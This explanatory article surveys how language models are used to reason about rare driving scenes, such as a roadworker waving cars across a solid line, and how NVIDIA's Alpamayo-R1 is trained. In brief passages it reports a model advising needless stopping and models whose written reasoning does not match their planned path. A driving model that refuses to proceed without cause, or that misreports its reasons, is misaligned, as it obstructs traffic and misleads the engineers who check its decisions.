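# Language-model reasoning for unusual situations in autonomous driving

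## Rare traffic scenes and why driving software fails on them

Driving software now handles ordinary traffic well, but it copes badly with scenes that its developers did not foresee and that rarely appear in its training data. Since 2023, researchers and car companies have tried to address this with language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, so that the software can reason about a scene in words before the car moves. A roadworks site shows the difficulty. Cones block the right-hand lane of a two-lane street. The traffic light ahead is green, which normally means drive straight on, and a solid line separates the lane from oncoming traffic. A worker in a reflective vest stands by the first cone and waves the waiting cars over the line into the oncoming lane.

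Most drivers manage this even if they have never seen the same arrangement before, because they start from general rules. The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), a treaty whose member states must bring their own road rules into line with it, ranks the instructions of authorised officials directing traffic above signs, lights and road markings. It also requires every driver to exercise "due and proper care" and to be able to stop within the distance visible ahead. Whether a roadworker counts as an authorised official depends on national law. In California, it is unlawful to disobey a person who directs traffic around roadworks (FindLaw, *California Code, Vehicle Code*, section 21367). From rules like these, the driver works out that they should cross the line where the worker points, go slowly enough to stop if a car appears from the other end, and move back after the last cone.

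The derivation depends on facts as well as rules. The driver has to infer from the vest and the cones that the person is directing traffic and not, say, greeting a colleague. Reading the signals also takes knowledge. Under *Flagger Control* (2026), the rules of California's transport department, Caltrans, a worker releases stopped cars by showing them the SLOW face of a paddle and beckoning with the free hand, so "slow" combined with that gesture means "go". The same rules forbid bare hand signals where both directions share one lane, unless police or emergency responders give them. A Californian worker who only waves on such a road is breaking the rules, but the driver still has to decide what to do.

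Too much caution is also a mistake here. The convention forbids drivers to travel "abnormally slowly without proper cause" and requires them to avoid obstructing traffic. A car that stops at the cones and stays there avoids a collision, but it blocks the street and may prompt drivers behind to pull out around it.

### Two designs and how each goes wrong

Driving software usually follows one of two designs. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), describes the older one as a pipeline of separately built stages. One stage maps the road, another detects objects, a third predicts how other road users will move, and the last plans a trajectory, which is a series of timed positions for the car over the next few seconds. Each stage passes its result to the next in a fixed format, and engineers write many of the rules by hand.

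At the roadworks, the detection stage might output one pedestrian standing at the edge of the lane, eleven cones, one green light and one solid line. If the format has no entry for a person with authority over traffic, the worker's authority, which is the most important fact in the scene, is lost before planning begins. The planner has rules against crossing solid lines and for keeping clear of pedestrians, so the car will probably not move. Hu and colleagues point out that later stages amplify perception errors, so if the detector mistakes the worker's paddle for a fixed stop sign, everything after it plans around a stop sign.

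A programmer can add an entry for people who direct traffic, and a rule that lets the car cross the line on their signal, but the next variant may need another fix. Fu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Drive Like a Human*, give the example of a pickup truck carrying traffic cones across an intersection. Software that brakes for cones may brake for the truck. Developers can write a rule about cones on vehicles, or collect more data on them, but the repaired software may then fail where cones on the ground do close the road. Fu and colleagues infer that such systems have an inherent limit. One example cannot establish that, but it does show why each repair tends to require another.

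The newer design is end-to-end driving, in which one trained network maps sensor data to a trajectory, without separately built perception and planning stages. Developers usually train it by imitation, using recordings of human driving to adjust the network's parameters so that the average gap between its trajectory and the driver's shrinks. Camera data doesn't have to be converted to a fixed format before planning, so the worker's gesture can in principle affect the steering.

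Training reduces the network's average error, and rare scenes have little effect on that average. If three moments in every ten thousand come from such scenes, and the network's error there is a hundred times its usual error, the average rises by only about 3%, so training does little to improve how the network handles them. A recording also shows what the driver did but not why. In a recording of the roadworks, a car crosses a solid line. The network may link that manoeuvre to the worker's wave, to the cones, or to the car in front, which crossed first. All three fit the recording equally well, but only the link to the worker gives the right behaviour when the worker turns the paddle to STOP.

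*Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) attributes the brittleness of imitation-trained driving in rare and dangerous scenes to the scarcity of examples and the network's limited grasp of causes. *nuReasoning* (2026), which introduces a dataset of rare scenes with written reasoning, similarly points out that the training signal still consists mostly of trajectories and detected objects. Collecting more recordings is of limited help because, as *CLAP* (2026) explains, layouts, weather, time of day and surrounding traffic combine into more variants than anyone can record. Frequent retraining on unusual scenes can also make a network lose skills it had before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

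### The long tail

The long tail is the large set of traffic situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter for safety. The name comes from a chart that ranks situations by frequency, with a few tall bars on the left and a long, low stretch to the right. *CLAP* adds to this definition that an individual long-tail scenario is often rare in the training data but critical to safety once the car is on the road.

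Developers cannot ignore rare scenes, because a large fleet meets them every day. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and found the rare scenes they wanted in about 0.03% of the miles. At that rate, a person who drives 10,000 miles a year would cover about three such miles annually. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from 220.6 million three months earlier. The increase of 50.7 million miles in 91 days is about 557,000 miles a day, which would include about 167 miles of rare scenes at the same rate.

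If each scene takes up a tenth of a mile, which is only a guess, the fleet meets nearly 1,700 of them every day. Software that handled 99% of them correctly would still fail about 17 times a day. These figures are rough because the logs and the present fleet may cover different roads. The 0.03% also covers everything from construction zones to furniture on the road, so workers who wave cars across a line account for only part of it. But both numbers grow with the fleet, and Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relays a report that the company wants to expand its fleet to five times its present size of about 4,000 cars.

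Despite these failures, Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have over the same distance, according to the company's own comparison.

### Reasoning about the scene in words

A language model is a neural network that learns to produce text from an enormous quantity of human writing, which covers traffic law, roadworks and nearly everything else people do. The proposal is to use this knowledge in situations that driving data doesn't cover. The model could apply general rules to a new situation without needing a recording of that street, much as a human driver does.

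Fu and colleagues tried this in July 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on their own cone example. GPT-3.5 could not take in images, so another program first described two photographs to it in text. For a truck with cones in its bed, GPT-3.5 answered that there was no hazard and no need to slow down, and that needless braking could itself endanger traffic. For a similar truck with cones scattered on the road around it, GPT-3.5 answered that the car should slow down and keep a distance. It gave both answers without anyone having written a rule about cones. Because the researchers tested only two photographs, which they picked themselves, the results show that such reasoning is possible but not how often it succeeds.

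Their other trials were more mixed. In a simple highway simulator, GPT-3.5 passed more than 60% of its runs without any training on driving. That is remarkable for a text model but far below what a road would require. When two cars met in a lane with just enough room to pass, the model advised stopping and waiting, which the researchers judged safe but overly cautious. After they stored a correction in a memory the model could consult, it gave the advice they wanted in a similar scene.

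Other proposals followed within months. *DiLu* (2023) came out in September. Three more, GPT-Driver, DriveGPT4 and Driving with LLMs, followed in the first days of October, according to the bibliography of *Large Language Models for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2024). DriveMLM appeared in December. The British company Wayve also presented LINGO-1, an experiment with language in driving, that year. GPT-Driver planned by writing the car's trajectory as text, while DriveGPT4 also explained the car's decisions in plain language.

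Most later work uses models that take images as input. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM extended to output driving actions, usually a trajectory. Hu and colleagues write a VLA as a = H(F(x)), where x is the input, such as camera images, the car's speed and a route instruction; F is the VLM; and H converts the VLM's output into the action a.

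Many of these models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which describes the scene and the decision, before or alongside the trajectory. At the roadworks, a good trace might read, "The worker is sending cars into the left lane and my lane is closed, so I follow slowly." Some models then name the decision as a meta-action, a short label such as "yield" or "nudge left", before turning it into a trajectory. Alpamayo-R1 generates the trajectory after the trace, so the words can influence the path. Its trajectory has 64 points, ten for each second.

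One argument proponents make for this arrangement is that vision-language models have relevant knowledge. According to *CLAP*, they carry common sense about traffic rules and safety margins that is hard to express in purely geometric terms. *SteerVLA* (2026) adds that rare scenes often depend on unwritten social norms, which a camera image alone does not supply. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) argues that the bottleneck in rare scenes is now decision-making rather than perception, and that language is a natural medium for goals, constraints and reasons. On that view, the cameras will usually detect a worker waving at traffic, but it is harder to work out what the wave permits.

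NVIDIA's researchers put more weight on what the text makes possible. A model can reason in words about what would happen if it acted differently, and a separate program could check the trace while the car is driving. Engineers can read why the car did something, and in training they can reward good reasoning as well as good trajectories. These uses require the trace to specify an action. The same researchers complain that many traces contain only general advice to be cautious, which at the roadworks is compatible with stopping, creeping forward or crossing the line.

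Researchers test such claims in two ways. In an open-loop test, they compare the model's plan with recorded or rated trajectories without carrying it out. A common score is the average distance between the planned and recorded positions. It takes little computation, but Xu and colleagues object that it compares the plan with only one future when several would be reasonable. If the recorded driver waited for a second wave from the worker, a model that set off carefully at the first wave would score badly. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in a simulator or on a road, so its actions change what happens next. A model that stops at the cones for no reason then has to start moving again, and small steering errors can add up.

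Wagner and colleagues object that the models often lack reasoning-action coherence, meaning that the action stated in the trace doesn't match the trajectory. Models also hallucinate, describing things that are not in the scene. Writing out reasons adds to latency, the time from camera image to usable trajectory. The car therefore still needs a fallback, a simpler behaviour such as stopping safely, for when it cannot rely on the main system.

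## Where a language model sits in a driving system

Developers have put language models in five places in a driving system. The model can label training data, detect unusual scenes, advise a faster planner, send commands to a separate driving network, or plan the trajectory itself. The choice determines how quickly the model has to respond and how much harm a wrong answer can do. Hu and colleagues divide the designs in which the model takes part in driving into single models, which go from images to actions, and dual systems, which pair slow reasoning with fast execution. Models that advise a planner or send commands to a driving network belong to dual systems. The division excludes labelling, which happens before the car drives, and monitoring, which only reports on the scene.

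### Labelling data for a smaller model

A language model that runs only in the data centre does not have to keep up with live driving. It processes recorded drives and describes what matters in each one, and developers use the descriptions to train a much smaller network for the car.

*HERMES* (Tang, You et al., 2026) uses a cloud VLM, Qwen3-VL-Flash, to annotate rare scenes from Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset. For each scene, the VLM receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and its intended direction, and fills in five fields: a description of the scene from each side, a risk level, a manoeuvre (go straight, turn left, turn right or stop), a short plan, and a reason for the plan. A text encoder turns the description into one vector and the other four fields into a second. A smaller network combines both vectors with its own camera features and the motion history, and outputs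 a trajectory of 20 points over five seconds.

The researchers limited how much the planning text can affect the path. If c is the network's own summary of the situation and r is the contribution from the planning text, the network continues with LN(c + 0.3r), where LN is a standard rescaling step. They kept the weight at 0.3 because the VLM may be wrong. They checked the training and validation annotations by hand, but could not do this for the official test set.

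Removing the text lowered the validation score from 6.81 to 6.21 on a ten-point scale based on human ratings of trajectories. Removing the motion history had a larger effect, lowering the score to 5.51. All these tests were open-loop, so they did not show whether the network could recover from its own mistakes.

HERMES is only partly a teacher, because its smaller network also needs the annotations as input at test time. A car that used it would need a cloud VLM to keep writing new descriptions during the drive. Distillation avoids this because only the smaller "student" model drives the car. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training large "teacher" models that are too big for a car, then training student models to retain the teachers' abilities.

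If the recordings include a drive past the roadworks described earlier, a good label would identify the worker's wave as the reason the car crossed the line. The recording alone does not include that reason. But if the car later encounters a worker who has turned the paddle to STOP, it has no language model on board to work out what has changed, so it depends on what the network learned in training.

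Labelling errors also spread through the fleet. If the VLM regularly describes waving workers as pedestrians about to cross, every car may learn to wait for them. But developers have time to find such errors before they train on the labels.

### Watching for odd scenes

A monitor runs while the car is driving. It receives a description of the scene and reports whether something in it is likely to mislead the driving software, but it does not plan a path.

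*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes an early language-model monitor for driving software. The monitor is meant for scenes where the software recognises every object but misinterprets what the objects mean. For example, Tesla cars had reacted to unlit traffic lights on the back of a truck and to pictures of stop signs on billboards. An object detector lists the objects in the camera image, and a language model judges from the list whether anything could cause the driving software to misbehave. In the simulated driving tests, its judgements generally agreed with human reasoning.

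Running a large model on every camera frame takes too long. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues therefore split the work into two steps in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024). The fast step turns the current observation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes, and compares it with embeddings of ordinary scenes. If the match is poor, a slower generative model chooses a fallback. Meanwhile, the planner keeps to paths from which the car can still carry out any of the fallbacks. The fast check detected anomalies better than GPT models that reasoned in text, even when a fairly small language model produced the embeddings.

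At the roadworks, the detector may report every object correctly. A green light above a closed lane is an odd combination, so a good monitor should flag it, and the car would probably slow down and stop. Another system or a person then has to work out that the wave permits the car to cross.

The monitor could also miss the problem. If its stored scenes include many ordinary roadworks, this one may look familiar, because the descriptions of a worker waving and a worker just standing there may differ by one word. If the detector doesn't list the wave, a monitor that relies on that list cannot detect it.

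Later systems use alarms of this kind to save computing time. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 130 methods, describes designs that start compute-heavy reasoning only in uncertain or high-risk scenes. If the alarm misses such a scene, the reasoning never starts.

### Advising a faster planner

A language model used as an adviser suggests what the car should do. A faster system produces the trajectory and can continue if the advice comes late.

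*DriveVLM* (Tian, Gu and colleagues, 2024), from Tsinghua University and the carmaker Li Auto, described one of the first such systems. Its VLM receives camera images from the past three seconds. It describes the weather, road and lanes, picks out the objects most likely to matter, and chooses a sequence of meta-actions from 17 types. It then specifies the details of each decision, including which object the action concerns and how long it should last, and finally writes a trajectory as text.

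Because VLMs judge positions poorly and run slowly, the researchers added two things in a version called DriveVLM-Dual. Where an object that the VLM has picked out matches one from a 3D detector, the VLM also receives the measured position and past movement. The VLM's trajectory then becomes the starting point for a conventional planner:

W_fast = Planner(W_slow, f)

W_slow is the VLM's trajectory, f is the planner's other input, and W_fast is the refined trajectory. The VLM and the planner run independently, and the planner can use the VLM's trajectory selectively.

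On nuScenes, a dataset of mostly ordinary city driving, DriveVLM alone did worse than VAD, the planner it was supposed to help. DriveVLM's trajectories were on average 0.40 metres from the recorded ones and led to a collision in 0.27% of cases, compared with 0.37 metres and 0.14% for VAD. Together they reached 0.31 metres and 0.10%. This supports combining the two, but it is weak evidence about rare scenes. On the researchers' own collection of difficult scenes, DriveVLM's meta-actions scored 0.37 for similarity to human annotators' choices, compared with 0.19 for OpenAI's GPT-4V.

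Tian and colleagues also installed the system in a car, with each part running on its own processor. The VLM took 0.41 seconds on average. In one of their published examples, the VLM correctly identifies a traffic officer's gesture as a signal to proceed. This resembles the roadworks case, but it is one example that the researchers selected.

In Senna, which followed in October 2024, the VLM passes a decision to an end-to-end planner, which produces the whole trajectory. The VLM takes six images from around the car and produces structured text, according to *Embodied4C* (2025). Senna's weak point is that the planner does not always follow the VLM's decision. In *Senna-2*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted the planner's trajectories back into decisions such as "decelerate" or "turn left" and compared them with the VLM's choices. Senna's agreement score was 0.637, where 1 is perfect.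 In one simulated run, the VLM correctly called for braking, but the planner responded too late and the car hit the vehicle in front.

The successor, Senna-2, trains specifically on cases where the two parts disagree, which raised the score to 0.760. The researchers also rebuilt 256 risky recorded scenes as closed-loop simulations to test whether the advice helped. The planner alone caused a collision in 28.8% of them, compared with 14.4% when a VLM advised it and 7.7% after the full training. This is fairly strong evidence that advice can help, although it comes from the system's own developers. A collision rate of 7.7% is still high, even for scenes chosen because they are dangerous.

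The VLM's advice also goes out of date. Senna-2's VLM cannot run ten times a second on a car's hardware, so the planner uses stored output from the VLM's last run. *ETA* (2025) describes how often to query the large model as a trade-off between accuracy and speed. At the roadworks, the stored advice may still be to follow the wave just after the worker has turned the paddle to STOP. The fast planner then has to react to the paddle without the VLM's help.

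#### PlusAI and Waymo

Two companies describe advisers in their own vehicles. One is PlusAI, which develops self-driving trucks. *How SuperDrive's Vision-Language Model Tackles the Unexpected*, by Ganguli, its vice president of research and development, opens with almost the same roadworks scene. A VLM called Reasoning, which has no access to the controls, processes camera images once or twice a second and suggests a plan, such as slowing down or shifting lanes. A faster end-to-end model, Reflex, determines how to carry out the plan, and a third component, Guardrails, checks the result before the truck acts.

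Ganguli argues that one or two frames a second is enough because the trucks' sensors have a range of up to a kilometre. At 65 miles per hour, that gives about 34 seconds of warning. The argument works well for a sign that announces a lane closure, but less well for a hand signal. A wave that lasts one second may appear in only one or two frames, and the worker can change the signal when the truck is already close. PlusAI tests Reasoning in simulation and in "shadow mode", where the system records its suggestions without acting on them. The company aims for commercial use in 2027 and calls the performance so far impressive, but gives no figures.

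Waymo connects its VLM more closely to the rest of the system. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data and quickly locates objects. The VLM, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets the camera images. Both send their output to the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on the road, but the lane beside it is clear. The car has room to drive past, but the VLM can send a signal that prompts it to turn around or take another route.

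A diagram in a 2026 Waymo presentation shows that the VLM outputs embeddings as well as text. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that, during training, errors in the decoder's output lead to corrections in the VLM and the sensor encoder as well as the decoder. The VLM can therefore learn to supply information the decoder can use, which might reduce the kind of mismatch found in Senna. Waymo's posts do not report how often the decoder acts on the VLM's signals or how often the VLM runs.

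Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the VLM's contributions "hints" and argues that VLMs are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness to drive alone. A separate validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. This is a sensible precaution, but at the roadworks, the layer will reject the right trajectory if it applies the rule against crossing solid lines without exception, so it also needs the worker's signal as an input.

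### Giving orders to a driving network

In *SteerVLA*, the language model's output is an order, and the network that drives cannot proceed without it. A high-level VLM receives the front camera image, the car's speed and heading over the past six seconds, and a route instruction. It writes a reasoning trace about nearby road users, followed by a meta-action. A second network, the low-level policy, takes the camera image, the car's recent motion and the meta-action, and outputs the path. In symbols:

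(c, m) ~ π_high(c, m | o, ℓ)

A ~ π_low(A | o, m)

The observation o covers the image and recent motion, ℓ is the route instruction, c is the trace, m is the meta-action and A is the planned path. The second line does not include c, so the low-level policy receives the meta-action without the reasons for it. Anything that should affect the path therefore has to be in the meta-action or visible in the image.

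For this reason the orders are unusually detailed. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewrite the labels in an existing dataset using the car's recorded speed and heading. An order to slow down for a stop sign might become one to brake hard and drift slightly to the right before stopping. At the roadworks, a suitable order would be to move slowly left around the cones while watching for oncoming cars.

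SteerVLA was tested in closed loop on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator. The benchmark's driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by penalties for infractions. SteerVLA scored 90.71, and the best earlier system, SimLingo, scored 85.94. On 11 types of scenario that the researchers classed as long-tail, SteerVLA scored 91.91 and SimLingo 83.87. Most of that gap came from a few types. In construction zones, SteerVLA scored 96.50 to SimLingo's 62.66, but with jaywalking pedestrians it scored 95 to SimLingo's 100.

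Each type had only five or ten routes, so one bad run can move that type's average by several points. The construction scenario is also easier than the roadworks described here. The car has to get around the site and merge back into traffic, but the scenario's description does not mention a worker whose signals the car must obey.

SteerVLA builds its low-level policy on SimLingo, a single model, and adds a high-level VLM. Adding the VLM while keeping SimLingo's original labels raised the score by 2.87 points. The refined labels and reasoning traces added another 1.90. Splitting the system into two models therefore seems to have helped more than the better labels and traces did, although some of the gain may come from having a second network.

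The main obstacle is speed. SteerVLA issues 20 commands per simulated second, and the simulator pauses while the system computes each one. Each cycle takes 2.51 seconds, about fifty times too long for a real car in moving traffic. The researchers had not tried to make the system faster.

They also report two kinds of failure. With only a front camera, the system can miss vehicles that approach from the side or rear, such as an ambulance. It also recovers poorly after a wrong instruction has put the car in an unusual position, such as after a premature lane change. A car halfway into the oncoming lane at the roadworks, with another car coming towards it, would be in such a position.

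### One model that reasons and plans

The last arrangement has no separate planner. One model takes in the images, can write out its reasons, and produces the trajectory.

Waymo's EMMA, a research model from October 2024, is based on Gemini. It takes camera images, a command such as "turn left", and the car's past motion in text form, and outputs a series of future positions (Vanhoucke, in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*). EMMA writes these positions, the locations of objects, and the layout of the road as text.

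The attraction is that no information has to pass through a narrow handover, so the worker's posture, the paddle, the cones and the car ahead can all affect every point of the path. AI Engineer (2025), in notes on a talk about EMMA, describes a closely related case in which the car must obey a person directing traffic instead of the traffic light.

Waymo's *Introducing EMMA* (2024) reports that the model could not process long video sequences, did not use lidar or radar, and needed to run faster. Waymo also wanted a way to verify the model's intermediate decisions. The limit on video length would matter at roadworks. If a worker shows STOP and then lowers the paddle to talk to a colleague, the car has to keep following the last instruction.

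Other single models turn reasoning into movement differently. ORION (2025) combines a module that summarises past frames, a language model that reasons about the scene, and a generative planner that produces the trajectory. AutoVLA (2025) has a codebook of vehicle movements, so it can output a movement the same way it outputs a word. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, whose training the next section describes, also belong to this group. A later section examines whether the trajectory in such models depends on the reasoning trace.

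On Bench2Drive, the single models ORION and AutoVLA scored 77.74 and 78.84, well below SteerVLA. But SimLingo, also a single model, scored 85.94, which is closer to SteerVLA's score than to ORION's, so these results do not show that single models are the wrong choice. Differences in training data and method may matter as much as where the language model sits.

Companies also disagree about whether a single end-to-end network should drive the car. Tesla and Wayve favour one large network and expect simple designs to improve most as they grow. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that a design like EMMA makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.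 The objections concern speed, accuracy and the difficulty of proving that a single network is safe. Waymo has a commercial interest in this view, but it has also built and tested both kinds of system. Understanding AI suggests that the real differences are smaller than either side admits, noting that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert" subsystem.

The roadworks example shows why the separate parts matter. Suppose the person by the cones is hailing a taxi, and the model mistakes them for a worker directing traffic. That mistake then affects both the written reasons and the path, and no other component has its own interpretation of the scene. An independent check could still prevent a collision with an oncoming car, but it would have much more trouble establishing that the person had no authority to wave the self-driving car across.

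The table compares the five placements, using the systems above for the speeds.

| Placement | How often the model runs | Influence on the car | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline teacher | Once per recording, with no time limit | Indirect, through what the smaller model learns | A repeated labelling error can reach the whole fleet, but developers can check the labels first |
| Monitor | Fast check throughout the drive; slow reasoning only after an alarm | Can trigger a fallback | A false alarm stops the car needlessly; a missed alarm leaves the ordinary planner to cope alone |
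| Slow adviser | About one to two and a half times a second at PlusAI and in DriveVLM | Suggests a plan or path, which the planner may not follow | Bad or outdated advice can mislead the planner, and good advice can go unused |
| Source of orders | At every planning step in simulation, but with 2.5 seconds of computing each time | Sets the manoeuvre that the driving network carries out | A wrong order usually becomes a wrong manoeuvre, from which the car may not recover |
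| Single model | For every new trajectory | Produces the trajectory itself | The car follows a wrong trajectory unless a separate check stops it |

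## Training a driving model to reason before it acts

A general vision-language model may describe roadworks accurately but be unable to plan a path past them. Developers have to teach it which facts matter to a driver, how to produce a trajectory, and how to make the trajectory match its written reasoning. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, which the company renamed Alpamayo 1 in January 2026, is a good example because NVIDIA has published the method and a trained model.

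### Flaws in earlier reasoning data

The training requires recorded drives with written explanations of what the driver did. Several such collections already existed, but *Alpamayo-R1* argues that their explanations teach the wrong things. Many are as vague as the advice to be cautious mentioned earlier. One describes a construction worker at the side of the road and adds "Please follow his instructions", but doesn't include the instructions.

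Other explanations give irrelevant causes, such as sunny weather or a wide road. Drivers do many different things on sunny days, so the weather can't explain why a particular driver braked.

A less obvious flaw is that the people who wrote the explanations often saw the whole clip, including what happened after the driver's decision. They might write that the driver crossed the line because the oncoming lane was empty, even though the camera shows the empty lane only after the car has pulled out. The driving model has to decide without those later frames, so if it trains on such explanations, it learns to name causes it cannot see, which is close to learning to hallucinate.

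### Chain of Causation labels

NVIDIA calls its replacement Chain of Causation. Each label contains a driving decision, its causes, and a short reasoning trace that connects them.

Annotators choose the decision from a fixed list of 15 entries, seven about speed and eight about steering and lane position, taking at most one from each group. "Yield", for example, means slowing or stopping to give priority to a particular road user. An "out-of-lane nudge" means briefly crossing a lane line to get around a blockage and then returning. Every entry corresponds to a movement of the car, so a program can check whether a trajectory matches it.

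Annotators can record as a cause anything that directly influenced the decision, such as another road user, a traffic light, the lane markings or construction. They should prefer immediate causes to background ones. For example, when a car is third in the queue at a red light, the immediate cause of its stop is the stopped car in front, and the light is a background cause.

Annotators mark a keyframe just before each decision takes effect, usually half a second before the driver starts to change speed or direction. To keep later events out of the explanation, they first watch only the two seconds before the keyframe and list the possible causes. They then watch the next six seconds, identify what the driver did, and write a trace that uses only causes from their list. For decisions that take longer, such as waiting for a gap in traffic, they mark a range of keyframes.

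A label for the roadworks might look like this:

| Part of the label | Content |
|---|---|
| Speed decision | Follow the vehicle ahead |
| Steering decision | Out-of-lane nudge to the left |
| Causes | Cones close the car's lane; a worker in a reflective vest is waving cars to the left; the car ahead is crossing the line |
| Trace | "Follow the car ahead slowly and nudge left over the solid line, because cones close the lane and the worker is waving traffic around them." |

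The green light does not appear, because it doesn't explain why the driver crossed the line. The worker's wave does.

The format still fits this scene imperfectly. The closed list has no entry for obeying a person who directs traffic. If the worker's paddle shows STOP, the annotator has to choose between "yield", which is for other road users' priority, and "stop for static constraints", which is for things like red lights and stop lines. The two-second window can also exclude the real cause. If the worker waved three seconds before the keyframe and then lowered their arm, the annotator has to mark the cause as unobserved.

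Labelling by hand is slow, so NVIDIA aimed for human-verified labels on only about 10% of the data. A second annotator checks each human label, and experienced auditors check 10–20% of them again. A large vision-language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, labels the rest of the data using steps similar to the human annotators', with the car's recorded motion as an extra input. The resulting dataset has 700,000 video segments.

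To check the labels, NVIDIA had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 of them, such as whether the stated cause really explained the decision. The structured traces scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones. This comparison is not very independent, because NVIDIA also names GPT-5 as an example of a labelling model, and the questions test the same properties that the format requires. But GPT-5 agreed with human evaluators 92% of the time, so the improvement is probably real even if its exact size means little.

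### From images to a path

Alpamayo-R1 treats each driving moment as one sequence: camera images, the car's past motion, the reasoning trace, and the trajectory. Each part depends on everything before it. If o stands for the images and past motion, R for the trace and τ for the trajectory, then:

P(R, τ | o) = P(R | o) × P(τ | o, R)

The model first generates a reasoning trace from the scene, then generates a trajectory from both the scene and the trace. Because the images are still an input at the second step, the network could still learn to plan from them alone.

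The released model takes four frames from each of four cameras over 0.4 seconds, according to its model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025). That is a short time in which to recognise a wave, and annotators see two seconds, so a label can include a gesture that the model's images do not show. The software also shrinks each image to 320 by 576 pixels. By a rough calculation, a paddle half a metre wide and 30 metres away would then be a few pixels across in the wide-angle image and about 18 in the telephoto one.

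#### Acceleration and curvature

The model doesn't output positions directly. NVIDIA found that sensor noise in recorded positions often made training harder. The model instead outputs 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for every tenth of a second. Each pair has an acceleration, a, and a curvature, κ, which measures how sharply the path bends. The equations for a unicycle, a simplified vehicle that can only move in the direction it points, convert these numbers into positions. For a car at (x, y) with speed v and heading θ, the values after a time step Δt are:

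v′ = v + aΔt

θ′ = θ + κ(vΔt + ½aΔt²)

x′ = x + ½Δt(v cos θ + v′ cos θ′)

y′ = y + ½Δt(v sin θ + v′ sin θ′)

The first equation updates the speed. In the second, the part in brackets is the distance travelled, so the heading changes by the curvature times that distance. The last two move the car using the average of its old and new velocities. At 5 metres per second, for example, a curvature of 0.05 per metre turns the car by about 1.4 degrees in one step. To get around the cones, the car needs several left-turning steps, then right-turning ones to straighten up. Unlike a list of separately predicted points, the path cannot jump sideways.

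#### Flow matching

There is often more than one good path. At the first cone, a driver could set off immediately or wait for a second wave. A network that learned to output the average of the two might creep forward and stop halfway across the line. Alpamayo-R1 therefore has a separate trajectory decoder that uses flow matching, a method that turns random noise into a plan in small steps, so different noise can lead to different plans.

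Let u be the 64 pairs from a recorded drive, and ε a list of random numbers of the same length. During training, the developers mix them:

u(t) = t·u + (1 − t)·ε

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is what the driver did. The direction from the noise to the recording is u − ε. The decoder learns a function d that predicts this direction from the mixture, the scene and the trace, by making the average size of d(u(t), o, R) − (u − ε) as small as possible. To plan a new path, it starts from fresh noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the predicted direction:

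u(t + δ) = u(t) + δ·d(u(t), o, R)

With δ set to 0.1, this takes ten steps.

NVIDIA compared the decoder with a model of the same size that output the trajectory as a series of tokens, the small units that language models read and write. With flow matching, 97% of trajectories kept acceleration within a comfortable range, against 44% for the other model. In simulation, the average distance between incidents rose from 0.59 to 1.27 kilometres, not counting those in which another road user hit the car from behind.

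### The stages of training

Training starts from Cosmos-Reason, an NVIDIA vision-language model that has already learned from 3.7 million questions and answers about visual scenes.

In the first stage, the model learns to drive from recordings. The VLM learns to predict each acceleration and curvature value in a trajectory as a token, for a total of 128 tokens. NVIDIA also trains the flow-matching decoder, which uses the VLM's internal state but does not change the VLM. On the road, the car follows the decoder's path and does not use the trajectory tokens.

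The second stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the Chain of Causation labels. The training adjusts its parameters to make each labelled trace and recorded trajectory more probable:

Loss = −E[log π(R, u | o)]

Here π is the probability that the model assigns, and E is the average over the dataset. Training on this loss teaches the model to produce traces that resemble the labels, but such traces can still be false. For example, a sentence about a pedestrian may be likely on a city street even when no pedestrian is there. The loss also doesn't directly measure whether the trace and the trajectory agree.

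#### Reinforcement learning and its rewards

The third stage addresses these weaknesses with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different outputs and learns from their scores. For each scene, it produces a group of complete answers, each with a trace and a trajectory. NVIDIA uses a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares the reward r of each answer with the group's average, r̄:

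A_i = r_i − r̄

w_i = exp(βA_i) / Σ_j exp(βA_j)

Training raises each answer's probability in proportion to its weight w. The constant β sets how strongly training favours the best answers. If three answers have rewards of 2, 4 and 6 and β is 1, the best one gets about 87% of the weight. A penalty also discourages the model from moving far from its state after the second stage, in case the rewards are misleading.

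The reward combines scores for reasoning quality, agreement between reasoning and trajectory, and trajectory quality. A large reasoning model scores reasoning quality by comparing the new trace with the labelled one. It gives 5 if the behaviour and the causes fully match, and 0 if the trace is unrelated to the label or contradicts it. The scoring model receives only the last camera frames before the decision. Still images cannot show whether a raised arm is waving, so the model depends heavily on the label for gestures.

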